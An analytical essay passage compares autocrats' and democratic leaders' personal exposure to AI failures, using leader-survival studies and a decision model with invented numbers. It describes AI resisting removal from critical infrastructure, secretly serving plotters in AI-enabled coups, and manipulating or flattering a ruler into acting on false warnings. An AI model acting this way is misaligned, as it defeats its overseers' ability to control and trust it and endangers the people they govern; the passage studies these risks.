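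The evidence that defeat threatens autocrats more than democratic leaders is weak. The gap between the two effects is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means that if defeat affected both groups equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large up to one time in ten.

By contrast, an earlier study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson (1995) found that long experience in office protected autocrats much more than it protected democratic leaders. The study covered wars between 1816 and 1975, and found that defeat and heavy losses made leaders of every kind more likely to lose office. On that evidence, an autocrat who has ruled for twenty years is safer than Debs and Goemans's average suggests. The 1995 study also found that democratic leaders choose wars they are less likely to lose, which leaves fewer democratic defeats to study.

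Part of the disagreement may come from treating all exits from office as one outcome. In Goemans's 2008 draft, which covers 2,130 leaders in 164 countries, defeat in war had no significant effect on the risk of regular removal but strongly increased the risk of irregular removal. At one point the draft has "decreases" instead, but this must be a slip, because the stated conclusion, the hypothesis that Goemans reports as confirmed and the estimated probabilities all require "increases".

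Defeat in war greatly raises a leader's chance of irregular removal in mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features. A leader of such a regime who had come to power irregularly and stayed at peace had a 15 per cent chance of irregular removal within a year. If he started a war and lost it, the chance was 37 per cent within a year and 62 per cent within five. For the president of a democracy who had come to power irregularly, defeat raised the one-year chance from 6 to 15 per cent. Defeat seems to make irregular removal more likely everywhere, but in democracies such removals are rare to begin with.

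Goemans's explanation centres on the army. Defeat often leads to a reorganisation of the armed forces that ends officers' careers, so a coup may be their best way to save their jobs. Defeat also persuades many people at once that the leader is incompetent, so each can expect others to join an attempt to remove him. Goemans gives the example of Greece, where army officers forced King Constantine I to abdicate in 1922 after a disastrous war with Turkey, and a firing squad shot several of his former ministers.

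Defeat therefore raises an autocrat's exposure, because it makes him more likely to lose office and the extra removals are mostly irregular. The right break-even chance for this kind of failure is thus closer to 4.4 per cent than to 8.5 per cent.

### Blame and vulnerability

The political scientist Sarah Croco found that domestic audiences are willing to punish culpable leaders who lose a war but spare other leaders who lose. She calls a leader culpable if he was in office when the war began, or if he took over during the war and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. In *Understanding Leader Behavior*, Croco adds that blame is easier to assign than scholars usually assume, especially in matters of security.

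Blame matters little if people can't act on it, so in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, Croco and Jessica Weeks (2016) considered both whether a leader was culpable and whether the country's institutions left him vulnerable to removal. War outcomes affected how long culpable democratic leaders and culpable, vulnerable autocrats stayed in office. They made no difference for less vulnerable autocrats, culpable or not.

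Two defeats fit this pattern. Leopoldo Galtieri led the Argentine junta that invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and his fellow generals forced him out within days of Argentina's surrender. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years after his army was driven from Kuwait in 1991.

If Croco and Weeks are right, the 2.3 in Debs and Goemans's model averages together autocrats who are much more likely to lose office after a defeat and autocrats whose risk barely changes. This matters for the argument about AI because the autocrats who face the worst fates after losing office are often the hardest to remove. A personalist ruler is more likely than a party leader to survive a failure because he has no politburo to vote him out, but he is also likely to fare worse if he is removed, so his overall risk from a failure could be higher or lower than a party leader's.

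Croco argues in *Peace at What Price?* that researchers should study individual leaders' attributes instead of grouping leaders by regime. That is a fair objection to any simple comparison of autocrats with democratic leaders, including the one in this argument.

A leader who approves the deployment of an AI system is culpable in much the same way as one who starts a war. By analogy with Croco's definition, a successor from the same party would inherit the blame if the system failed later, but an opposition leader who won an election before the failure would not. An autocrat who has ruled for fifteen years has no predecessor to blame, but he might blame the engineers or a foreign enemy, and his control of the press would make people more likely to believe him.

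### Natural disasters

The best evidence on failures outside war comes from *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2013). It examined whether how long 1,111 leaders stayed in office between 1961 and 2004 was related to disasters in their countries, controlling for the leader's age and the country's population, income and economic growth.

Their theory is based on the size of a leader's winning coalition, the supporters he needs to keep power. In a military regime this may be a small circle of senior officers, and in a democracy it is a large part of the electorate. A leader who depends on a few people can buy their loyalty with money and privileges, but one who depends on millions can't pay them all individually, so he has to provide things that benefit everyone, such as flood defences and competent rescue services.

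The results fit the theory. In the most autocratic systems, five disasters in a year raised a leader's hazard of losing office by about 20 per cent. In the most democratic systems, they lowered it by about 7 per cent if nobody died, perhaps because elected leaders can hand out aid and look competent. If 10,000 people died, the democratic leader's hazard nearly doubled, while the autocrat's hardly changed.

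Disasters endanger autocrats mainly by helping their opponents to organise. They crowd angry people together in camps and can weaken the state's ability to watch and punish them. Burma's ruling generals made no effort to evacuate people before Cyclone Nargis struck in 2008, and within a week of the storm the army was forcibly clearing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. Quiroz Flores and Smith contrast two earthquakes in China. The government mounted a large relief effort in Sichuan in 2008, where it feared protest, but only a half-hearted one in remote Qinghai in 2010, where neglect did the government little harm.

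These estimates rely on disaster reports that are much fuller for some countries than for others, and a simple count gives a minor flood the same weight as a great earthquake, although the researchers got similar results from earthquakes alone. Death tolls of 10,000 occur in only about 1 per cent of cases overall and about 0.2 per cent in democracies, so the near-doubling for democratic leaders relies heavily on the pattern in smaller disasters. Autocracies may also hide deaths, which would make any effect on their leaders harder to detect.

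Economic trouble appears to endanger autocrats more than deaths do. In Quiroz Flores and Smith's main model, each percentage point of lost growth raised the hazard of losing office by about 4 per cent in the most autocratic systems and by almost nothing in the most democratic. Losing five points of growth would then be about as dangerous to an autocrat as five natural disasters. Goemans also found that poor growth made irregular removal more likely.

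An example with invented starting risks shows how much the type of failure matters. Suppose an autocrat has a 10 per cent chance of losing office in an ordinary year and a democratic leader has a 25 per cent chance. Applying the estimated effects of disaster and defeat directly to those risks, and then the 41 and 7 per cent punishment rates, gives:

| Failure | Leader | Added chance of losing office | Added chance of punishment |
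|---|---|---|---|
| Five disasters, 10,000 deaths | Autocrat | 2 points | 0.8 points |
| Five disasters, 10,000 deaths | Democratic leader | About 23 points | 1.6 points |
| Defeat in war | Autocrat | 13 points | 5.3 points |
| Defeat in war | Democratic leader | No significant effect | No significant effect |

After the disasters, the democratic leader is about twice as exposed to punishment as the autocrat, even though ousted democratic leaders face a much milder fate. If the autocrat's extra risk is all from irregular removal, the two are about equally exposed. After a defeat, the autocrat is clearly more exposed. This would be true even if defeat multiplied the democratic leader's risk of losing office by the same factor of 2.3, because that would add only about 2.3 percentage points to the democratic leader's chance of punishment.

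### Whether an AI accident is more like a defeat or a disaster

An AI accident, like a defeat, results from a decision, in this case the decision to deploy the system. It is therefore probably worse for a democratic leader than a natural disaster that kills as many people. The economist Ahlerup points out that voters who don't blame a government for a natural hazard may still hold it responsible for the losses and for the quality of the relief effort. After an AI accident, they could blame it for the hazard too.

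Whether an autocrat keeps office after a policy failure probably depends more on who gets hurt than on who is to blame. If an AI system cut off a province's electricity for a week and hundreds of people died, the victims would mostly be people whose support he doesn't need. The risk to him would be much closer to that of a flood than that of a lost war. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 was a technological failure, and the Soviet state was plainly responsible for it. The plant's director went to prison, but Mikhail Gorbachev stayed in power for more than five years afterwards.

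An accident in the armed forces or the security services would be more like a defeat. Officers who had lost soldiers, or who expected to lose their own careers, would have a motive to remove the leader. A failure of the systems that watch and control the population would give the leader's opponents the same opportunity that Quiroz Flores and Smith attribute to natural disasters. A long economic breakdown would be somewhere in between.

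Most AI accidents would therefore probably resemble disasters from an autocrat's point of view, because most uses of AI are civilian. The argument from personal exposure is weak for these accidents. It is stronger for AI that runs weapons, police or large parts of the economy, although the size of the risk still depends on the ruler's starting position. If a failure as damaging as a defeat multiplied a 5 per cent yearly risk of losing office by 2.3, it would add about 6.5 percentage points. That is above the 4.4 per cent break-even for a ruler whom soldiers or a crowd would remove, but below the 9.5 per cent break-even for the average leader of a dominant-party regime.

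## Which AI failures would harm the ruler personally

A leader can lose control of an AI system without being in personal danger, while a small failure that the public barely notices could kill him. An autocrat has much more to fear than a democratic leader from failures in the systems that guard him or keep him informed. If an accident hurts only the public, it is unclear which of them is more exposed. In a catastrophe that kills or disempowers everyone, the autocrat is no more exposed than the democratic leader.

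### Degrees of loss of control

In a playbook for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) graded failures by the harm they do to society. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate an economic cost. They distinguish three degrees, according to how many people a failure harms, how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop:

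- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one case, a coding system deleted a company's entire database although its user had told it not to change anything.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind, including wars and engineered pandemics.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios all end in human extinction.

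Stix and colleagues set the boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion, a figure they took from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country and adjusted for inflation. They don't think deviations should count as loss of control.

The financial damage from an AI failure is a poor measure of the danger to a ruler. Suppose the AI system that controls the doors of a presidential palace malfunctions one night and lets in assassins, who kill the ruler. The damage might come to a few million dollars, and the guards could switch the system off by morning, so the failure would count only as a deviation by the playbook's standard. A week-long national power cut could cost tens of billions of dollars and still leave the ruler in office.

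The broader definition from Chin and colleagues, in which control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, fits the ruler's situation better because it requires us to say who has lost control, and of what. They list four things that anyone needs in order to stay in control:

1. the ability to set goals and change them
2. a working cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it
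3. enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
4. subordinates whose goals are close enough to one's own

A ruler has a sensing problem if his intelligence reports are wrong, and a problem with a subordinate's goals if his security chief wants his job. The definition is so broad that a ruler would lose control in some small way every day. Chin and colleagues' examples of AI that is out of line with its owner's goals include an airline chatbot that promised discounts against company policy.

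The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly, counting only systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the same definition. A system that secretly obeyed a plotting general would not count, although it would threaten the ruler just as much.

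Outsiders still find it hard to judge how reliably anyone can control today's AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined how the AI company Anthropic had assessed the danger of its models pursuing unintended goals. But they relied solely on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

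How much a failure threatens a ruler depends on who gets hurt, who gets the blame and whether he can recover:

| Failure | Who is hurt first | Who gets the blame | Can the ruler recover? | Autocrat's extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contained accident | The public | Operators and local officials, sometimes the leader | Usually | Uncertain |
| Systems that guard the ruler fail or serve someone else | The ruler and his allies | The ruler, for misplaced trust | Only if some armed units stay loyal | Large |
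| A system steers the ruler | His advisers and rivals, then the ruler | The ruler, for decisions that look like his own | Only if he has other sources of information | Large |
| A general catastrophe | Everyone | Whoever built the system, if anyone is left to blame them | No | None |

### Accidents that harm the public

In one of the playbook's scenarios, which Stix and colleagues took from work by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Patients and businesses suffer most, and the head of government is in no physical danger.

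An autocrat can often shift blame to his officials. In June 2022, when people in the Chinese province of Henan tried to travel to protest over their frozen bank savings, their Covid health codes had turned red, which barred them from doing so. Local officials had reportedly changed the codes to stop the protest. The authorities disciplined five officials, and the scandal did no obvious harm to Xi Jinping.

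Blaming officials works less well when a policy is closely associated with the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how anger over China's zero-COVID lockdowns and health codes built up until banners on a Beijing bridge attacked "the dictator" in October 2022. Protests spread to several cities in November, and the government dropped many of its restrictions in December. Xi kept his job. To threaten a ruler as much as zero-COVID threatened Xi, an AI accident would probably have to last a long time and result from a policy closely associated with him.

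The ruler's ability to recover also depends on what it takes to stop the system. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control from the adversarial kind, in which the AI works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends automatic cut-offs like the circuit-breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. Stopping an adversarial system may require gradually harsher measures, from isolating a few machines to shutting down national networks and even the power supply.

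An autocrat can cut off a province's internet to contain an AI accident without a court or parliament delaying him. But if his police use the same network to watch the population and receive orders, the shutdown gives his opponents a chance to act against him. A prime minister has less to fear from a week without surveillance. An autocrat may also hear about the accident late, since officials who expect punishment have good reason to hide it, and by then containing it may require a much larger shutdown.

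An autocrat could therefore be more or less exposed to this kind of accident than a democratic leader. Judging by how often ousted leaders are punished, the average autocrat is more exposed only if the accident is at least about one-sixth as likely to topple him as to topple a democratic leader. There is not enough evidence on AI accidents to say whether they would meet that condition.

### Surveillance that misses threats or creates them

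Rulers guard themselves partly by finding out who might move against them. A government that uses AI for this misses plotters if the system flags too few people, and turns innocent people against the regime if it flags too many. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the calibration dilemma.

The dilemma is severe because plotters are rare. Suppose a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The police would make thousands of enemies by pursuing every case, but the system is useless if they ignore its alerts.

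Limiting what the system can do on its own doesn't solve the problem. If it can act on its own alerts, for example by blocking people from trains, even a small error rate creates thousands of grievances. If officers check each alert first, the backlog grows and the government loses the speed it bought the system for.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic doesn't support their conclusion that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. If accuracy rose to 99.999 per cent, the same scan would produce about ten false alarms, roughly one for each real threat. AI agents could also investigate each flagged person before the police got involved, which would reduce both the errors and the backlog.

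Such improvements would weaken their other arguments less. People learn which words and movements attract attention, and avoid them. Local officials whose careers depend on keeping order also have an incentive to report less trouble than there is. A more accurate model that learns from their reports may only reproduce their underreporting more faithfully.

Some evidence for this comes from China. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) combined an AI experiment with data on Chinese censorship. AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, because people who fear punishment reveal less of what they think. Accuracy fell most in times of crisis, when people showed their true opinions. Models have improved a lot since then, but they may still struggle to detect opinions that people carefully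 hide. If so, a ruler's warning system would be least reliable in a crisis, when he most needs it.

Rulers misjudged their public support long before AI. At its height, Nicolae Ceaușescu's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, according to Yuval Noah Harari in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. Yet when Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest on 21 December 1989, he apparently expected a show of support and looked bewildered when the crowd began to jeer. The army changed sides the next day, and a firing squad shot him on 25 December.

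Iran's rulers survived a similar failure. They had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept defying it, and the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

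The main difference between Bucharest and Tehran was whether armed men obeyed orders. A ruler can survive bad surveillance if he still commands enough force. Surveillance errors therefore endanger him most when the army's loyalty is in doubt, which is also when officers are likely to hide what they think.

A democratic leader is much less exposed to these errors. If a British police system wrongly flagged 10,000 people, the prime minister might face lawsuits and a hostile press, and might lose votes. But he can learn roughly how unpopular he is from opinion polls and elections, and his rivals can oppose him openly, so he does not need AI to identify them.

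### Guards that serve someone else

Surveillance helps keep a ruler in power only if somebody acts on what it finds, and a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey (Lian, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026). A ruler who replaced them with armed drones and automated command systems would instead depend on whoever controlled the software.

Secret loyalties matter a great deal to an autocrat. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups uses the term for an AI system that appears to serve its official users while secretly serving someone else. That might be a senior official, someone at the company that built the system, or a foreign government if the system came from abroad. Such a system could obey every order for years and fail its owner only during a coup.

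Human guards have done the same. In October 1979, Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. But Kim then needed other people's support, and the army arrested him within hours. A conspirator with secret command of automated forces might need far fewer supporters.

Autocrats traditionally protect themselves by dividing their forces. Saddam Hussein, for example, had a Republican Guard to protect him from the regular army, and a Special Republican Guard to protect him from both. Commanders of rival forces distrust each other, which makes it hard for them to plot together. But if each force ran on a copy of the same AI model, a secret loyalty in that model could turn all of them against the ruler at once. The ruler could buy from several suppliers instead, but only a few companies build the most capable systems.

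He could also have experts inspect the system, but then he would have to trust the experts. A democracy can give that job to several bodies that answer to different people, such as a parliamentary committee and an independent regulator. An autocrat who did the same would create institutions with inside knowledge of his defences.

Ordinary malfunctions could also harm the ruler. Stix and colleagues warn that they would still occasionally cause a loss of control even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals. A command system that crashed during an uprising could be as dangerous to the ruler as one that had turned against him.

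If the guards fail, the ruler's recovery depends on what the plotters don't control. During Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used a video call broadcast on a private television channel to urge people to take to the streets. Much of the army had stayed loyal, and the coup collapsed overnight. A ruler who had put his communications and all his armed units under one AI system would have nothing comparable to fall back on if that system failed.

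In this case, an autocrat is more exposed than a prime minister mainly because an overthrow is more likely, rather than because the punishment would be worse. A prime minister overthrown by automated forces would also have lost office irregularly, and so would face a similarly high risk of punishment. But whoever captured a prime minister's bodyguards would still face a parliament, courts and armed forces with no personal tie to the prime minister, and many voters and officials would refuse to accept the result. In a personalist regime, capturing the ruler's guards may be enough to take control of the state.

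That difference would shrink if a democracy automated its armed forces under a single chain of command. Forethought's report treats AI-enabled coups as a danger to established democracies for this reason. For now, elected leaders need such systems less, because they don't rely on troops who will fire on crowds to stay in office.

### Systems that steer the ruler

A ruler can also lose control while everyone still obeys him. In the Spotmedia interview, Harari argues that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, who might overthrow them or turn them into puppets. He argues that an autocrat who gives AI too much power could become its puppet in the same way.

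Harari thinks this would be much easier in a dictatorship than in a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a highly centralised state, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. The dictator dies if he refuses and the warning is true, but has a loyal minister killed if he agrees and it is false. He cannot check the warning in time, and anyone who might later tell him that the algorithm was lying could be its next target.

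The usual advice for limiting AI does little to prevent this. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, and a system that just gives advice seems to need very few. But if the dictator trusts its advice, it can act through his authority without needing many permissions itself. They also warn that a highly advanced system could manipulate users into granting it more permissions, and a dictator can grant almost any permission by himself.

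Any of this could happen without the system seeking power. It might only have learned that its user reacts well to warnings about traitors and badly to doubts about his plans. Chin and colleagues count it as a possible loss of control if AI recommendations on the use of force change a government's strategic goals. A leader whose human advisers already flatter him may not notice that the system has started to as well.

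A puppet ruler might keep his palace and title for years, but by the definition of a leader used here, he has already lost office because somebody or something else holds the power. His position is also very insecure. He may have imprisoned or killed the people most likely to defend him, and the public will blame him for decisions he only appeared to make. If the public revolts, he faces the fate of an ousted dictator. Even without a revolt, he is safe only as long as he remains useful to whoever or whatever holds the power.

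Harari's historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26 and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control most of the information that reached him. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius learned of Sejanus's plot from a letter that his sister-in-law Antonia sent with a trusted slave, outside the channels Sejanus controlled. The letter saved Tiberius, who had Sejanus arrested and executed in AD 31. An autocrat who let one AI system both advise him and screen his messages might never get such a letter.

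One reply to Harari is that democracies concentrate power too. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, so an AI could prompt a launch order by misleading only the president. The institutions that are supposed to check the president may also be less independent than they look. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a handful of companies control the most advanced AI. If legislators, judges and journalists all rely on the same two or three models, a fault in one model could mislead many of them in the same direction.

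This is a good objection to the claim that democracies are safe, but it does less to show that democratic leaders and autocrats face similar personal risks. A president who follows bad AI advice for months can expect public criticism from people who would gain by exposing the mistake, and he will probably leave office through an election or a resignation. An autocrat's subordinates would risk their lives by telling him he had made the same mistake, so they might find it safer to remove him.

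### Why a weak point might still be careful

Harari concludes in *Nexus* that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". But in the interview he says that no dictator would want to build an AI that outmatched him and that he could not control, which seems to give dictators a reason to be careful.

Both claims could be true, because one is about what happens once a ruler trusts a dangerous system and the other is about how willing he is to trust it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autocrat has a 2 per cent chance of relying on a manipulative system and a democratic leader has a 5 per cent chance. If the system then captures the state 80 per cent of the time in an autocracy and 10 per cent of the time in a democracy, the overall chances of capture are 1.6 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The autocrat's state is more than three times as likely to be captured, even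 though he is much more careful.

It is less clear that autocrats would be more careful. A ruler who distrusts everyone may distrust the AI too, but if he believes that his defence minister might kill him, he could decide that the AI is safer. Harari also describes a dilemma for a dictator who wants to be cautious. He could set up a body of people to supervise the AI, but a body strong enough to overrule the AI might also be able to limit him.

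The ruler would also have to be afraid early, when he is first considering the system and can still refuse to rely on it. Once it controls what he sees, he may never find out that he has anything to fear. In that respect, an AI that steers him is worse than a disloyal guard, whose betrayal is at least obvious when it happens.

### Catastrophes that spare nobody

If AI killed everyone, the outcome would score 100 on the severity scale for both the autocrat and the democratic leader, so neither would have a greater personal reason than the other to avoid it.

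The democratic leader would have slightly more to lose. With the invented weights used earlier for exile, prison and death, ordinary loss of office has an average severity of about 21 for an autocrat and 4 for a democratic leader. Being killed in a catastrophe has a severity of 100, so it is 79 points worse than ordinary loss of office for the autocrat and 96 points worse for the democratic leader, who would lose a safe retirement as well as office. For a leader who expects to be removed by force, losing office has a severity of about 44, and the catastrophe is only 56 points worse. These differences may not affect anyone's decisions, since most leaders presumably want to live and care about their families. But they give the democratic leader more reason to be cautious, the opposite of what the argument from personal exposure predicts.

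Gruetzemacher notes that humanity could permanently lose control to AI without going extinct, and that people could instead be completely marginalised. Stix and colleagues left this outcome out of their playbook because it is so uncertain. Its effect on a former autocrat is hard to predict. He would lose his guards and his money, but the rivals who might have imprisoned or killed him would have lost their power too. New rulers usually punish old ones to stop them from coming back, but an AI that had disempowered everyone might not need to. A former prime minister would lose a pension and a few board seats, and would otherwise be in much the same position.

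Elon Musk warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence could unseat the Communist Party. Such a system could unseat an elected government just as easily, so although Chinese leaders may well have taken the warning seriously, that wouldn't show that autocrats have more to fear from superintelligence than anyone else.

A ruler's own restraint also can't protect him from this danger. Stix and colleagues observe that events in one or a few countries could start a strict loss of control that affected every country. An autocrat who refused to let an uncontrollable system near his own guards would still be exposed to one built by another government or a foreign company.

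## When fear of ouster favours caution and when it favours a gamble

A ruler who faces a harsh fate after office has more reason to avoid AI that raises his total risk of losing power, but also more reason to adopt AI that lowers it. The premise that fear favours caution therefore holds only for systems that raise the risk. It is weakest for a ruler who already expects his enemies to overthrow him soon.

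### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is about to lose office can be in the same position as a football team that is a goal down in the last minute. The team may send its goalkeeper forward for a corner, because conceding a second goal would make almost no difference and scoring would save the match.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explained how a country can push its own leader to gamble. A leader usually knows much more than the public about whether a foreign war is worth fighting. The public can't check the decision, so it has to judge the leader by how the war turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but the public sometimes removes a good leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult case. The threat also gives a losing leader a reason to fight on when a well-informed public would stop, because peace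 now means certain removal and the leader might still win.

None of this requires a harsh fate after office. Losing office is bad enough, so elected leaders can gamble too.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that a leader can also have reason to gamble when everyone knows how a conflict is going. A leader in their model survives if more than half of the selectorate, the people who have a say in choosing the leader, back them, and each member is more likely to do so if the outcome is good. Suppose there are 200 members and each has a 40 per cent chance of backing the leader. The leader then has well under a 1 per cent chance of a majority. A gamble that is equally likely to raise each member's chance of backing the leader to 60 per cent or cut it to 20 gives the leader about an even chance of survival, although the average outcome is no better.

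For a leader who starts at 60 per cent, a gamble of the same size would reduce the chance of survival from near certain to even. A leader's temperament can therefore stay the same while they act recklessly in a bad position and carefully in a good one.

Goemans and Fey give the introduction of a new weapon as an example of a gamble, and deploying an AI system untested in a crisis would be a similar one. The theory may also apply to systems already in use. A ruler who has staked his reputation on an AI system might leave it running after it starts to misbehave, because switching it off would mean admitting failure and his engineers might still fix it. In a dissertation on how civil wars end, Prorok (2013) argues that leaders blamed for a war have this kind of incentive to prolong it. By the same logic, a successor with no political tie to the ruler who bought the AI system could shut it down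 with less risk to himself.

### Truncated punishment

A gamble is most attractive to a leader when failure would leave him little worse off. Theories of diversionary war, which a leader starts abroad to save his position at home, describe this as truncated punishment. As Goemans explains it, a leader may rationally start a war if defeat would not make him much more likely to lose office and victory would keep him in office longer.

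Suppose a leader is certain to lose office if a policy fails. Failure then adds 20 percentage points to the risk for a leader who already has an 80 per cent chance of losing office this year, and 95 points for one who has a 5 per cent chance.

A ruler's punishment can reach a limit in severity as well as in probability. If rebels are likely to kill him when they reach the capital, a failed AI system can do little worse to him personally.

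The danger comes from rulers who expect to be ousted and harshly punished soon, because a failed gamble would add little to the punishment they already expect. A king whose enemies would shoot him if he fell, but who is very unlikely to fall, still has a great deal to lose from a failed gamble.

### A model of the decision

A simple model can include both caution and gambling. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A ruler decides once whether to deploy an AI system, and the model considers only losses of control that would end his rule. It uses these quantities:

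- **V** is the value to him of keeping office.
- **F** is the cost to him of ordinary ouster, meaning any loss of office that does not result from losing control of the AI.
- **C** is the cost to him personally of losing control of the AI.
- **h** is his chance of ordinary ouster without the system, and **h′** is his chance with it.
- **q** is the chance that he loses control of the system.
- **B** is any other benefit of the system, such as economic growth, which he receives whatever happens.

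Without the system, he keeps V unless he is ousted and pays F if he is, so his position is worth V − h(V + F) on average. With the system, he gains B, has a chance q of paying C, and otherwise faces the new ouster risk h′. That is worth B − qC + (1 − q)[V − h′(V + F)]. Comparing the two shows that he should deploy if

B + (V + F)[h − (1 − q)h′] > q(V + C)

The left side is what the system brings him, including any protection from ordinary ouster. The right side is the expected cost of losing control. Rearranging gives the highest chance of losing control that he would accept:

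q = [B + (V + F)(h − h′)] ÷ [(V + C) − h′(V + F)]

C depends on how the system fails. It is close to F if automated guards let plotters into the palace, and far above F if the AI kills everyone.

### Three systems compared

Suppose that office is worth 1 to both an autocrat and a democratic leader. Ordinary ouster costs the autocrat 4 and the democratic leader 0.2. Each has a 10 per cent chance of ordinary ouster without the AI. Three different systems then give these results:

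| System | Assumptions | Highest q the autocrat accepts | Highest q the democratic leader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the economy | h′ = 10%, B = 0.05, C = F | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Protects the leader | h′ = 5%, B = 0, C = F | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Protects the leader, but could kill everyone | h′ = 5%, B = 0, C = 10 | 2.3% | 0.55% |

The economic system fits the argument from personal exposure. Both leaders gain 0.05, but if they lose control, the autocrat loses 5 through removal from office and punishment, compared with 1.2 for the democratic leader. The autocrat is therefore about four times as cautious.

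With the protective system, F cancels out and the autocrat is no more cautious than the democratic leader, because losing control would be exactly as bad for each leader as ordinary ouster. Each therefore wants the lowest total chance of losing power. Without the system, that chance is 10 per cent. With the system, it is also 10 per cent if q is 5.3 per cent, because the leader faces a 5.3 per cent chance of losing control and a 5 per cent risk of ordinary ouster in the other 94.7 per cent of cases. If q is lower, the system makes a leader safer, however bad the fall would be.

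A harsher fate after ouster still strengthens a ruler's motive to deploy the AI if it lowers their total risk, or to refuse it if it raises that risk. If q is 3 per cent, the protective system cuts the total risk to about 7.9 per cent, and the autocrat values that reduction about four times as much as the democratic leader does. If q is 8 per cent, the total risk rises to 12.6 per cent, and the autocrat has about four times as much reason to refuse as the democratic leader.

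The argument reverses for the third system. Both leaders would lose equally from a catastrophe, but the autocrat has more to gain from protection against ordinary ouster because he would face a worse fate if ousted. He therefore accepts about four times as high a risk of killing everyone as the other leader does.

These numbers exaggerate the differences between average leaders. They make ordinary ouster 20 times as bad for the autocrat. The earlier estimate, which applied invented severity weights to real punishment rates, was about five times. If the autocrat's F is 1 instead of 4, the gaps shrink but the pattern is the same. He accepts a risk of 2.8 per cent from the economic system and 0.92 per cent from the one that could kill everyone, and the protective system's threshold stays at 5.3 per cent.

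The most cautious ruler may be one who could ordinarily retire in comfort. Suppose a party leader's colleagues would let him retire with a loss of only 0.2, but losing control of the AI would bring down the whole party and leave him with a loss of 4. He would accept only a 1.2 per cent risk from the protective system, compared with 5.3 per cent for both the autocrat and the democratic leader in the table. A Chinese leader could be in this position if he expected to retire like Hu Jintao but feared being executed like Ceaușescu if the party fell. Premise three fits him better than a personalist ruler who expects to be killed however he loses power.

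### Wanting control and refusing to deploy

The model also gives the value each leader places on a more controllable system. A small reduction in q, the chance of losing control, is worth the size of the reduction multiplied by (V + C) − h′(V + F). For the protective system, this multiplier is 4.75 for the autocrat and 1.14 for the democratic leader. Cutting the chance from 4 to 3 per cent is therefore worth 0.0475 to the autocrat and 0.0114 to the democratic leader.

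Both leaders would deploy this system at 4 per cent, but the autocrat would pay about four times as much for better testing or a more reliable off switch.

For the system that could kill everyone, the multipliers are 10.75 and 10.94. The two leaders value control almost equally, because most of what they would lose is the same. But the autocrat would deploy it at a much higher risk.

An autocrat's spending on AI control is therefore poor evidence that he will hold back, and it could even lead him to deploy sooner. Neither leader would use the protective system if it had a 7 per cent chance of escaping control, but both would use it if research cut that chance to 4 per cent.

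The comparison of what the two leaders would give up for control assumes that both value office equally. An autocrat who has used his position to make his family rich may value it much more, and would then be willing to give up more for control.

### How secure the ruler already is

The two leaders in the model start with the same risk of ouster, but real leaders don't. If a system halves the risk of ordinary ouster and losing control is no worse than ouster, the acceptable risk depends heavily on the starting point:

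| Ruler | Ouster risk without the AI | Ouster risk with it | Highest q accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monarch or party leader | 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Leader in the model | 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Typical military ruler | 18% | 9% | 9.9% |
| Ruler facing a revolt | 80% | 40% | 67% |

The 5 and 18 per cent figures are close to the yearly rates that Geddes and colleagues found for secure and military autocrats. The ruler facing a revolt is invented, but his willingness to accept a two-thirds chance of losing control shows how strongly a limit on punishment can favour a gamble.

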